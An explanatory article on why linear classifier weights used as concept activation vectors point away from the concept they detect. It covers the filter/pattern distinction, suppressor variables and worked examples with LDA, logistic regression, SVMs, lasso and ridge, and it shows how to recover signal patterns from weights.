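# Filter and pattern concept vectors: why classifier weights can point away from a concept

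## Concept vectors and the classifiers that produce them

A concept vector, or concept activation vector (CAV), is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that researchers use to represent something a person would recognise, such as stripes in a photograph, a plaster on a patient's skin or the truth of a sentence. Researchers usually train a simple classifier to tell examples with the concept from examples without it, then use the classifier's weights as the vector. Even when the classifier detects the concept well, its weights generally do not point along the concept. This mismatch matters a great deal for some uses of the vector and hardly at all for others.

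Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers produced by the previous layer and turns them into a new list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation for that input. A layer with 500 neurons therefore assigns every photograph a point in a 500-dimensional space. In a language model, the activation is commonly the hidden state at the last token (a word or a piece of one) of a text, which is a few thousand numbers long. No single number need mean anything to a human reader, but researchers who use concept vectors assume that some combination of the numbers does, and that adding the concept to an input shifts its activation in a roughly constant direction. The choice of layer also matters. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating Neural Space* that simple concepts such as colours and edges appear in early layers, and more abstract ones such as plasters appear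 closer to the output.

### The standard recipe

Most later work follows the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017). To find a vector for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier multiplies each number in an activation *a* by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant to give a score, *w·a + b*. It labels activations with scores above zero as "striped". The points where the score is exactly zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more). The concept activation vector (CAV) is the weight vector *w*, which is perpendicular, or normal, to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

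The method can be used for concepts that are not among the labels the network learned to predict, and Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with only 30 images from a search engine. Researchers have also used it on data other than photographs, for instance to study the chess concepts that the game-playing system AlphaZero acquired during training.

The method's inventors pointed out that any two sets of images will yield a vector, even two random sets. To guard against this, they repeat the fit, typically 500 times, each time against a fresh batch of random images. Each fit gives a TCAV score, which is the share of a class's inputs whose prediction would rise with a small step along the vector. They keep a concept only if these scores differ consistently from the neutral value of one half. This filters out meaningless vectors, but it does much less against a vector that tilts away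 from the concept in the same direction in every run, because the scores from those runs can also differ consistently from one half.

More data has the same limitation, because it makes the vector more stable but the result still depends on the fitting method. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes how the variance of the usual kinds of CAV falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

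A CAV also depends on the comparison set. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that different random samples give different CAVs for the same model and concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary". Sometimes the analyst changes the comparison on purpose. Kim and colleagues also trained "relative" CAVs to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. Such a vector represents what distinguishes stripes from other textures rather than from images in general.

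To check their vectors, Kim and colleagues sorted images by how closely the activations matched a CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes against a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. This is evidence that the vector ranks images sensibly, but a vector can do that and still point in a different direction from the one in which the concept moves the activations.

### What the classifiers optimise

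The recipe leaves the type of linear classifier open. Five are common in this literature:

- A support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice for CAVs, looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets and charges a penalty for points inside the margin or on the wrong side.
- Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and maximises the likelihood of the labels in the training data.
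- Ridge regression predicts the label as a number, +1 or −1, and minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights.
- Lasso also minimises the squared error, but its penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) maximises the variance of the score between the two classes relative to the variance within them.

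All five objectives measure how well the score predicts or separates the labels, and none includes a term for whether *w* matches the shift that the concept produces. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts logistic regression, which finds its direction by optimising classification over all the training activations, with the difference of means, which uses only the centres of the two classes.

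The methods overlap more than the list suggests. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that logistic regression and LDA share the same ideal direction when both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread. When there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are separable, which is common in large networks, logistic regression instead approaches the widest-margin solution as its penalty shrinks. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show that when the classes are equal in size and the penalty is very heavy, the weights from ridge regression approach a scaled-down copy of the difference between the class means. Two analysts who both report "a linear classifier" may therefore have rather different vectors, partly because of a penalty setting that neither thought much about.

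### A small numerical example

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and eight photographs produce these invented activations:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Striped B | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Striped C | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Striped D | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain E | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Plain F | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Plain G | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain H | 1 | 1 | 0 |

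The mean of neuron 1 is 7 for the striped photographs and 4 for the plain ones. The mean of neuron 2 is 3 for both. Subtracting the plain means from the striped means gives the class mean difference, (3, 0). Stripes therefore raise neuron 1 by 3 on average and do not change the mean of neuron 2.

Variance measures spread as the average squared difference from the mean. Within each group, neuron 1's values differ from their mean by 3, 1, −1 and −3, so its variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The variance of neuron 2 is 4. Covariance measures whether two quantities vary together, as the average product of their differences from their means. Here it is (6 + 2 + 2 + 6)/4 = 4, a large positive value, because photographs that raise one neuron's activation tend to raise the other's. The within-class covariance matrix is a 2 × 2 table with the variances 5 and 4 on the diagonal and the covariance 4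 in the other two cells.

A classifier's weight vector turns an activation into a score through a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Photograph A has activation (10, 5), so weights (1, 0) give it a score of 10·1 + 5·0 = 10, and weights (1, −1) give it a score of 10·1 + 5·(−1) = 5.

Researchers often measure how well such scores separate the groups with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Using neuron 1 alone, the striped photograph scores higher in thirteen of the table's sixteen striped–plain pairs, for an AUC of 0.81. Neuron 2 alone has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 ranks every pair correctly, for an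 AUC of 1, because the striped photographs all score 3 or 5 and the plain ones score 0 or 2.

LDA finds this combination by multiplying the class mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. Here the result is (3, −3), which has the same direction as (1, −1). The negative weight on neuron 2 subtracts variation that the two neurons share and that is unrelated to stripes.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The cosine similarity between (3, 0) and (1, −1) is 3/(3 × 1.41), or about 0.71, so the perfect detector points 45 degrees away from the direction in which stripes shift the activations.

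### Filter and pattern

Neuroimaging researchers encountered this problem before the term CAV existed. They also train linear classifiers on many channels at once, where a channel may be a scalp electrode or a small volume of brain tissue in a scan, and they often interpret the weights as meaningful. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) argued in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this interpretation confuses two objects.

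A filter is a set of weights, one per channel, chosen so that the weighted sum of the channels tracks the signal. Classifier weights are a filter in this sense, which is unrelated to the convolutional filters in image networks. A pattern gives the strength and sign of the signal in each channel. In the table above, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (3, 0). Someone who mistook the filter for the pattern would conclude that stripes suppress neuron 2, when they have no effect on it.

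In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) applied the distinction to neural networks. In their account, the pattern is the direction in the data along which the desired output varies. Pahde and colleagues later extended the distinction to concept vectors. A filter-CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier. A pattern-CAV comes from the reverse regression, which predicts the activations from the concept label. For a yes-or-no label, it is the difference between the class means.

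In the invented table, the pattern is the right answer because the two groups were constructed to differ, on average, only in stripes. Real example sets rarely differ in only one way. If the striped photographs were also brighter than the plain ones, the mean difference would include brightness as well as stripes.

### Three uses of a concept vector

Whether a tilted vector causes problems depends on its use. Schnoor, Said and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept, which the classifier's accuracy addresses, from whether the network uses that concept for its predictions, which requires a measure of sensitivity. Changing what the network does is a third use.

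For detection, any weights that rank examples correctly will do, because the user looks only at the score. Tilting the vector away from the concept even helps if it improves the ranking. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient, which has to read the intended command accurately. They contrast this with a surgeon deciding where to cut, who needs to know which tissue carries a function and could remove the wrong part by trusting classifier weights. Among neural-network methods, Pahde and colleagues cite post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which re-describe each input by its scores on a set of concept vectors and then fit another linear classifier to those scores. That classifier can make up for vectors that diverge from their concepts, and a filter-CAV is probably the better choice there.

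Measuring reliance, by contrast, depends on the concept vector's direction. The standard method takes the dot product of that vector and the gradient of the network's output, which lists how fast the output changes as each neuron's activation rises. Suppose the output depends on neuron 2 but not on neuron 1, so that its gradient is (0, 1). Stripes do not affect neuron 2, so the true sensitivity to stripes is zero. The pattern direction (1, 0) gives zero, but the LDA direction, scaled to length one, gives −0.71. An analyst using the LDA direction would wrongly report that stripes count against the prediction.

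The same problem arises when changing or removing a concept. Researchers often "steer" language models by adding a multiple of a concept vector to the hidden state. In the photograph example, adding (3, 0) to plain photograph G, at (3, 1), gives (6, 1), the position of striped photograph C. Moving G along the LDA direction until neuron 1 has also increased by 3 gives (6, −2). No photograph in the table has a negative value on neuron 2, so this intervention has changed something besides stripes. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models and found that the best direction for detection was not the best for steering in any of them.

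Removal matters most for artifacts, which are unintended features of the data that a model may exploit as a shortcut. A skin-cancer classifier might respond to plasters in the photographs instead of the lesions. One remedy is to train the model further with a penalty on the squared dot product between its gradient and the artifact's vector, which discourages any dependence along that direction. If the stripes in the table are the artifact and the output's gradient is (1, 1), the output responds to the stripes. But the gradient's dot product with the vector (1, −1) is 1 − 1 = 0, so the penalty is zero and the training leaves the shortcut in place.

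## Why a classifier's weights partly cancel noise

A linear classifier can improve its score by putting weight on channels where the signal is strong, and by using any other channel to subtract whatever obscures the signal there. In the photograph example, neuron 2 served only for subtraction. Haufe and colleagues point out that if a filter only had to amplify the signal, the best weights would be the signal's own pattern. But a filter also has to suppress distractors, which pulls the weights away from that pattern. The value of a weight does not show how much of it amplifies the signal and how much suppresses distractors.

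### A channel with no signal in it

The simplest case has two channels. Channel 1 records the signal *s* plus a strong distractor *d*, for which Haufe and colleagues suggest a heartbeat. Channel 2 records the heartbeat alone:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves exactly *s*, however loud the heartbeat is. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), so channel 2 gets as large a weight as channel 1 even though it contains no signal. We can infer from two non-zero weights only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

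The channels can also be periods of time instead of places on the scalp. Suppose a classifier distinguishes brain activity evoked by a stimulus from baseline activity, using the activity just before and just after the stimulus as its two features. The change between them is what distinguishes the two classes, so the classifier may put a large weight on the earlier period. Someone reading the weights might then conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus.

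The sign of the weight is no better a guide. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a variant in which x₁ = y − x₂, where *y* is the label and x₂ is independent of it. The best weights are now (1, 1), because x₁ + x₂ = y. If x₂ rises by 5 while *y* stays the same, x₁ falls by 5 and the score doesn't change. The weight on x₂ is positive, yet someone observing the whole system would find no dependence of the output on x₂. Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model's non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex may likewise mean that the model removes the attribute's influence from the other inputs, or it may mean that the model exploits the attribute.

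### Suppressor variables

A channel such as x₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the label that still improves prediction because it helps cancel a distractor. As *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) recounts, P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome could improve a prediction through its correlation with other predictors. He chose the name because such a variable suppresses irrelevant variance in those predictors.

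The effect follows from the ordinary formula for regression with two predictors, which *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* sets out. Write r_y1 and r_y2 for the correlations of the two predictors with the outcome, and r₁₂ for their correlation with each other. After scaling every variable to a variance of one, the weight on predictor 2 is

β₂ = (r_y2 − r₁₂ r_y1) / (1 − r₁₂²)

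β₂ can be nonzero even when r_y2 is zero. With r_y1 = 0.5 and r₁₂ = 0.6, for example, β₂ is −0.3/0.64, or about −0.47, and the weight on predictor 1 is 0.78. Predictor 1 alone explains 25% of the variance in the outcome. Adding predictor 2, which explains none by itself, raises this to 39%.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age. The model therefore gives age a weight, and a doctor who reads the weights may mistake age for a risk factor. In photographs, lighting, weather or an object that partly hides the subject could act as suppressors in the same way.

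*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) presents the arrangement as a causal diagram with arrows from the label and x₂ to x₁. On its own, x₂ gives no information about the label, but together with x₁ it gives a lot. For example, if the signal is either 0 or 1 and channel 1 reads 7, a heartbeat reading of 6 means that the signal is present and a reading of 7 means that it is absent. *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables* (Kim, 2019) gives an earlier causal treatment for educational and psychological measurement.

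Unlike a suppressor, a confounder is statistically associated with the label, because it influences both the label and another feature. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a watermark that appears mostly on images of one class. A model that relies on the watermark may fail on new images without it. Suppressors and confounders can both receive large weights, so a large weight does not show which of the two a feature is.

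### The Gaussian example in full

The heartbeat case is extreme because the subtraction is perfect. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues use two Gaussian classes, so that the noise in the channels overlaps only in part. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which gives a class mean difference of (3, 0). Channel 2 again has no information about the class. Both classes have the same covariance matrix:

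| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| Channel 2 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

As in the photograph example, LDA multiplies the class mean difference by the inverse of this matrix. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The determinant is 1.02 × 0.15 − (−0.30)² = 0.153 − 0.090 = 0.063.
2. To invert a 2 × 2 matrix, swap the two diagonal entries, reverse the signs of the other two and divide everything by the determinant. The rows of the inverse are (0.15, 0.30)/0.063 and (0.30, 1.02)/0.063.
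3. Multiplying each row by (3, 0) gives 0.45/0.063 = 7.14 for channel 1 and 0.90/0.063 = 14.29 for channel 2.

The weights are proportional to (1, 2). The channel with no class information gets twice the weight of the channel with all of it, and this time its weight is positive.

The number 2 comes from the noise. When channel 2 goes up by one unit within a class, channel 1 goes down on average by 0.30/0.15 = 2 units. Adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 therefore cancels all the noise in channel 1 that channel 2 can predict. For weights (1, *k*), the distance between the class means of the score is 3 whatever *k* is, while the variance of the score within each class is 1.02 − 0.60*k* + 0.15*k*². With classes of equal size, the correlation between the score and the label is 1.5 divided by the square root of 2.25 plus that variance:

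| Weights | Variance within a class | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| (1, 1) | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| (1, 2) | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| (1, 3) | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| (1, 4) | 1.02 | 0.83 |

The rise from 0.83 to 0.92 may look modest, but the share of misclassified examples falls from about 7% to about 1%.

Cancelling noise turns the LDA weights, (1, 2), away from the signal direction, (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is 1/√5, or 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. The weights turn this far because the strongest noise direction is roughly (1, −0.31), only 17 degrees from the signal. Weights at right angles to the noise direction would remove the strongest noise entirely, but they would also lose too much of the signal, so the LDA weights are about 81 degrees from the noise direction instead.

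Haufe and colleagues chose the covariance matrix to produce these weights, so the example does not show how large the tilt is in real data. But a large tilt does not mean the classifier fits badly, because for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, makes fewer errors on average than LDA with the true means and covariance.

### The general rule

The same calculation works for any number of channels. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, the LDA weights are

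w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The class mean difference contributes the signal, and Σ⁻¹ contributes the correction for everything else that varies. Using the covariance of all the examples together, instead of the covariance within each class, changes the length of *w* but not its direction. In the Gaussian example, the overall variance of channel 1 is 1.02 + 2.25 = 3.27, and the weights still come out proportional to (1, 2).

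Wilming and colleagues work out the two-channel case in general. Let only channel 1 carry signal, let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in the two channels, and let *c* be the correlation between the noise in one and the noise in the other. Then

w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂

In the Gaussian example, *c* is −0.77, s₁ is 1.01 and s₂ is 0.39, which gives 2 again. The formula does not include the strength of the signal, so making the concept ten times stronger would improve the accuracy without changing the tilt. The formula also gives a quieter suppressor a larger weight, because its small readings must be scaled up to offset the larger noise in channel 1. With the same correlation and half the noise in channel 2, the ratio would be 4.

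Channels that carry the signal can receive misleading weights too. Suppose the class mean difference is (2, 1), so the concept raises both channels, and the noise has variance 1 in each. If the noise correlation is 0.5, the LDA weights are proportional to (1, 0), and channel 2 seems irrelevant. If the correlation is 0.8, they are proportional to (2, −1), and channel 2 seems to count against the concept. Haufe and colleagues warn that a channel carrying the signal can receive a small or zero weight, or a large weight with the wrong sign.

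The weights point in the same direction as the signal exactly when multiplying the class mean difference by Σ only changes its length, that is, when the difference lies along one of the noise's principal directions. This is always true if the noise is uncorrelated across channels and equally strong in all of them. It can also be true when the noise is correlated, for example if two equally noisy channels carry the signal equally. Haufe and colleagues state the condition as uncorrelated channels, which is close but needs a qualification, because unequal variances can also change the direction. If the noise is uncorrelated but has variances of 1 and 4, a signal of (1, 1) produces weights of (1, 0.25), which are 31 degrees off. The weights then have the right zeros and signs but the wrong relative sizes. Haufe and colleagues consider uncorrelated channels very rare in neuroimaging data.

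### Rotated noise and logistic regression

LDA has an explicit formula for its weights, whereas logistic regression and SVMs find theirs by numerical search. Pahde and colleagues prove that the weights of these methods also point away from the concept. In their model, examples with the concept contain a signal of (1, 0), and the others don't. Every example also has independent noise with variance σ² in each channel and a distractor with variance 1 along the direction (sin α, cos α). The distractor is perpendicular to the signal at α = 0 and parallel to it at α = 90 degrees.

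For weights (1, w₂), the average gap between the classes is 1 regardless of w₂. The variance of the score is

σ² + w₂²σ² + (sin α + w₂ cos α)²

Setting the derivative with respect to w₂ to zero gives the value with the least noise:

w₂/w₁ = −sin α cos α / (σ² + cos² α)

The numerator is the covariance between the channels and the denominator is the variance of channel 2, so this is the ratio that Wilming and colleagues derive for LDA, in other symbols. Some values show how the tilt behaves:

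| Angle α | w₂/w₁ when σ² = 0.1 | Tilt | w₂/w₁ when σ² = 1 | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0° | 0 | 0° |
| 30° | −0.51 | 27° | −0.25 | 14° |
| 45° | −0.83 | 40° | −0.33 | 18° |
| 60° | −1.24 | 51° | −0.35 | 19° |
| 75° | −1.50 | 56° | −0.23 | 13° |
| 90° | 0 | 0° | 0 | 0° |

The tilt vanishes when the distractor is perpendicular to the signal, because the distractor then does not disturb the score. It also vanishes when the distractor lies along the signal, because channel 2 then holds no information about the distractor. Between these angles, weaker independent noise increases the tilt because channel 2 measures the distractor more accurately, so cleaner data can make the weights harder to interpret.

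Logistic regression favours weights whose scores have low variance because it maximises the log likelihood of the labels, which is a concave function of each example's score. Moving a score one unit in the wrong direction reduces the log likelihood more than moving it one unit in the right direction increases it, so extra noise with an average of zero lowers the expected log likelihood. Among all weights that give the same average scores, the tilted ones have the least variance and therefore the highest expected log likelihood.

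Pahde and colleagues conclude only that logistic regression has a non-zero probability of favouring a tilted vector over the true direction. Their argument supports the stronger conclusion that, with enough data, an unpenalised fit converges to the tilted direction. For every choice of w₁ and the constant term, the best w₂ has the same ratio to w₁, so the ideal solution must also have that ratio.

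### Rescaled features

A second proof by Pahde and colleagues needs no distractor. Multiplying one feature by a factor γ and refitting an unpenalised logistic regression divides that feature's weight by γ. The product of weight and feature stays the same, as do all the scores, probabilities and likelihoods, so the solution with the rescaled weight is still the best fit.

The signal changes in the opposite direction. If the concept used to raise the feature by 1, it now raises it by γ. The directions differ because a weight is a score per unit of the feature. For example, converting from volts to millivolts makes the signal's value 1,000 times larger and the weight 1,000 times smaller.

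If the signal is (1, 1) and both features have equal, independent noise, the classifier's weights are also proportional to (1, 1) and point in the same direction as the signal. Multiplying feature 1 by 10 changes the signal to (10, 1) and the weights to (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart, but the classifier still makes the same predictions.

A signal that lies entirely in feature 1 avoids this problem only if the fitted weight on feature 2 is exactly zero, which then stays zero. Real fits seldom produce an exact zero. Pahde and colleagues multiply the signal's axis by 1,000 in one of their two-dimensional experiments. If sampling error had left the original weights at (1, 0.05), a tilt of 3 degrees, the rescaled weights would be (0.001, 0.05), a tilt of almost 89 degrees.

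They add that researchers often don't normalise features when they train concept vectors. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would remove the dependence on arbitrary units but leave the correlations between features in place. In the Gaussian example of Haufe and colleagues, this scaling reduces the tilt from 63 degrees to 23. The proof covers only unpenalised logistic regression. With a penalty on large weights, rescaling also changes the predictions, because a feature with larger values needs only a smaller weight and so is penalised less.

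### A gap in the proof for support vector machines

Pahde and colleagues extend the result on rotated noise to the hard-margin SVM, which requires every training point to lie on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin. Consider *n* examples, half from each class, and a fixed weight vector *w*. The expected gap between the lowest-scoring example with the concept and the highest-scoring example without it, measured as a distance in activation space, is

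(difference in mean score − 2 × standard deviation of the score × m(n)) / length of w

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n/2 draws from a standard bell curve. It grows slowly with sample size, from 0.56 for two draws to 2.5 for a hundred. Because m(n) grows without limit, the noise term outweighs the rest in a large enough sample, so the tilted direction, which has less noise, must have the wider expected margin.

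The proof assumes that a line separates the classes perfectly, because a hard-margin SVM exists only in that case. However, it reaches its conclusion in the limit of a growing sample. Gaussian distributions have unlimited tails, so as the sample grows, some points will almost certainly end up on the wrong side of any line. The expected margin in the formula then turns negative and the SVM has no solution.

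How much this matters depends on the strength of the signal. With α = 45 degrees and σ² = 0.1, the tilted direction has a wider expected margin than the true one from two examples per class onwards, but by six per class the expected margin is negative in every direction. If the signal is ten times stronger, the tilted direction has the wider expected margin from about 130 examples per class, and that margin stays positive at any practical sample size. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for well-separated classes of moderate size, although the proof as written does not establish it.

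A simpler argument does not rely on the limit. In the same setting with a signal of 1, turning a vector of fixed length 5 degrees away from the signal reduces the gap between the class means by 0.4% and the standard deviation of the noise by 7.5%. For small enough angles, the benefit of less noise always outweighs the smaller gap, so some tilt widens the expected margin when each class has at least two examples. This argument compares directions fixed in advance, whereas an SVM chooses its direction after seeing the data, so it shows which way the noise pulls the solution but not exactly where the solution ends up.

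Most analysts use a soft-margin SVM, which allows some points on the wrong side of the boundary and so does not need separable classes. Its loss is a convex function of the score, so less noise at the same average score again means a lower expected loss. The reasoning for logistic regression therefore applies here too when the penalty on the weights is small. *A Bahadur Representation of the Linear Support Vector Machine* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2008) shows that, under suitable conditions, the coefficients of a linear SVM are asymptotically normal, which means that in large samples they scatter in a bell shape around fixed values, and these values include the tilt.

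Scatter in the fitted weights from sample to sample is a separate problem from the tilt. Pahde and colleagues also ran hard-margin SVMs on two round clusters centred at (0, 1) and (5, 1), with equal and independent noise in both channels. Such data has no shared noise to cancel, so the ideal weights point along the signal. Once the clusters began to overlap, however, the fitted vectors strayed from that direction, and different random samples gave different results. Since a strict hard-margin SVM has no solution for overlapping clusters, these runs partly reflect how the fitting software handles a constraint that cannot be met. With a method that tolerates overlap, more data would remove this scatter but not a tilt caused by correlated noise.

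### Why sparse or small weights do not help

Haufe and colleagues reject what they call the widespread intuition that adding a penalty to keep the weights simple will leave only the meaningful ones. The penalty favors simple filters, but a simple filter can extract a signal that is spread over many channels, and a complicated filter can extract a signal that is present in only one.

Lasso can keep a suppressor and drop a channel that contains the signal. Add a third channel to the heartbeat example:

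x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

x₃ = 0.4s + e

where *e* is independent noise. Let *s* and *d* each have a variance of 1, and let the lasso minimise half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. The solution is (0.8, −0.7, 0). It is sparse, and it would mislead anyone who read it as a map of the signal, because the pure heartbeat channel has a large weight and channel 3 has none. A penalty more than about three times as heavy removes the heartbeat channel, at a considerable cost in accuracy, but channel 3 does not enter at any setting. As Haufe and colleagues (2026) put it in their later paper, sparsity can reduce the number of features that someone has to investigate, but it does not guarantee that a feature with a non-zero weight is not a suppressor.

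Ridge regression shrinks the weights without setting them to zero. Its effect on LDA is to add a constant λ to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before the inversion. In the Gaussian example the ratio of the weights becomes

w₂/w₁ = 0.30 / (0.15 + λ)

With λ = 0.15, the weights are proportional to (1, 1), still 45 degrees from the signal, and the correlation with the label falls from 0.92 to 0.89. With λ = 0.45, the weights tilt 27 degrees from the signal and the correlation is 0.86. An extreme penalty brings the weights close to the class mean difference, but analysts usually choose the penalty by testing how well the classifier predicts new examples, so a suppressor keeps some weight as long as it improves prediction. In this example, analysts with plenty of data would choose a λ near zero, which leaves nearly the full tilt.

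Haufe and colleagues still regard penalties as indispensable when data are scarce, because penalties help the classifier estimate the signal accurately, and a pattern computed from the classifier depends on that accuracy. An analyst who believes that the signal occupies only a few channels can also put a sparsity penalty on the pattern itself, because a sparse pattern means that few channels contain the signal.

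## Recovering the signal pattern from weights or class means

An analyst can recover the signal's pattern from a linear classifier's weights and the data. Haufe and colleagues derived a formula that converts any linear filter into a pattern. For LDA and for least squares with a yes-or-no label, the formula gives the difference between the class means, which the analyst could have calculated without a classifier.

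### Forward and backward models

A forward model describes the data as a function of the signal. In the linear case,

x = As + ε

where x holds one example's readings in all the channels, s holds one or more signals (also called factors), and ε is whatever the signals do not account for. Each column of A is the pattern of one signal. Its entries give the change in each channel when that signal rises by one unit, so a zero means that the channel does not carry the signal. The Gaussian example follows a forward model with a single signal, the label, coded as +½ or −½. Its pattern is (3, 0).

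A backward model runs the other way and estimates the signal from the data:

ŝ = Wᵀx

The hat marks an estimate, and each column of W is a filter. A filter weight is the change in the score when one channel rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. In real data the others rarely stay fixed, so the weight is a poor guide to what the channel carries.

Neuroimaging researchers call fitting a forward model to known labels "encoding" and fitting a backward model "decoding". For scalp recordings, the forward model also describes the physics, because currents from different parts of the brain add up at each electrode, whereas for neural networks it is an assumption.

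### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an analyst has a filter matrix W and wants a forward model for the factors that it extracts, x = Aŝ + ε. Many choices of A would do if ε could be anything. Haufe and colleagues therefore require the residual ε to be uncorrelated with the extracted factors, so that A accounts for everything in the data that varies linearly with them. They prove that exactly one A meets this condition:

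A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹

Σx is the covariance matrix of the data over all examples, and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the extracted factors. The formula assumes that every channel has a mean of zero. It also assumes that no factor is a weighted sum of the others, because Σŝ would have no inverse if one were.

The proof needs only the two models and the condition. Write E[…] for an average over examples.

1. Multiply both sides of x = Aŝ + ε on the right by ŝᵀ and average. This gives E[xŝᵀ] = A E[ŝŝᵀ] + E[εŝᵀ].
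2. The last term is zero by the condition, and E[ŝŝᵀ] is Σŝ. So E[xŝᵀ] = AΣŝ.
3. The backward model gives ŝᵀ = xᵀW. So E[xŝᵀ] is also E[xxᵀ]W, which is ΣxW.
4. Therefore AΣŝ = ΣxW, and multiplying on the right by Σŝ⁻¹ gives the formula.

These steps show that no other A can satisfy the condition. To check that this one does, define ε as x − Aŝ. Then E[εŝᵀ] = ΣxW − AΣŝ, which is zero. An analyst can therefore always choose A to satisfy the condition, so it is not an assumption about the brain or network being studied.

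The formula also implies that WᵀA is the identity matrix, so each filter gives a score of one on its own pattern and zero on the patterns of the other factors. It gives zero on the residual too.

In the Gaussian example, the LDA filter is (1, 2) and the overall variance of channel 1 is 3.27, while the other entries of Σx are the same as within the classes. The conversion goes as follows:

1. Σx times the filter has the entries 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67 and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.
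2. The variance of the score is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67.
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives the pattern (1, 0).

The pattern's channel 2 entry is zero despite the filter's large weight there, because the score is uncorrelated with channel 2. The pattern is (1, 0) instead of (3, 0) only because of the units of the score. Rescaling the filter to (1/3, 2/3) puts the class means of the score one unit apart, and the formula then gives (3, 0). The residual is (−2x₂, x₂), and its score under the original filter is −2x₂ + 2x₂ = 0.

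The theorem describes the factor that the filter extracts, which may not be the one the analyst wanted. For example, the filter (0, 1) uses only channel 2 and separates the classes no better than chance. The formula converts it into the pattern (−2, 1), which correctly describes how the noise in channel 2 appears in the two channels but is unrelated to the classes. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking how well a filter predicts new examples before interpreting its pattern.

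### From the formula to a covariance

With a single factor, Σŝ is just the variance of the score, and Σx*w* is the covariance of each channel with the score. The formula becomes

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

An analyst can therefore run the filter on every example and measure how each channel varies with the filter's output, without building Σx. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this replaces a matrix of almost 17 million entries with a list of 4,096.

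For ordinary least squares, even the score is unnecessary. The method chooses *w* to minimise the average of (wᵀx − y)², where *y* is the label with its mean subtracted. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σx w = Cov(x, y)

The left side is proportional to the pattern, so the pattern of a least-squares filter is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the label. Solving the equation for *w* multiplies by the inverse of Σx, which causes the tilt. Converting the filter to a pattern removes the tilt by multiplying by Σx. The equation holds even when there are fewer examples than channels. Many filters then fit the training data equally well, but they all have the same pattern.

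Haufe and colleagues show that LDA is least squares with a suitably coded label, so the same result applies. The result also holds for weights computed from the within-class covariance Σ, which have the same direction, and Sadeghi and Becker give the exact relation. Write δ for the class mean difference and π for the share of examples with the concept. The overall covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, and multiplying it by the LDA weights Σ⁻¹δ gives

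Σx w = (1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ

The bracket is a positive number (6.36 in the Gaussian example), so the pattern points along δ whatever the balance between the classes.

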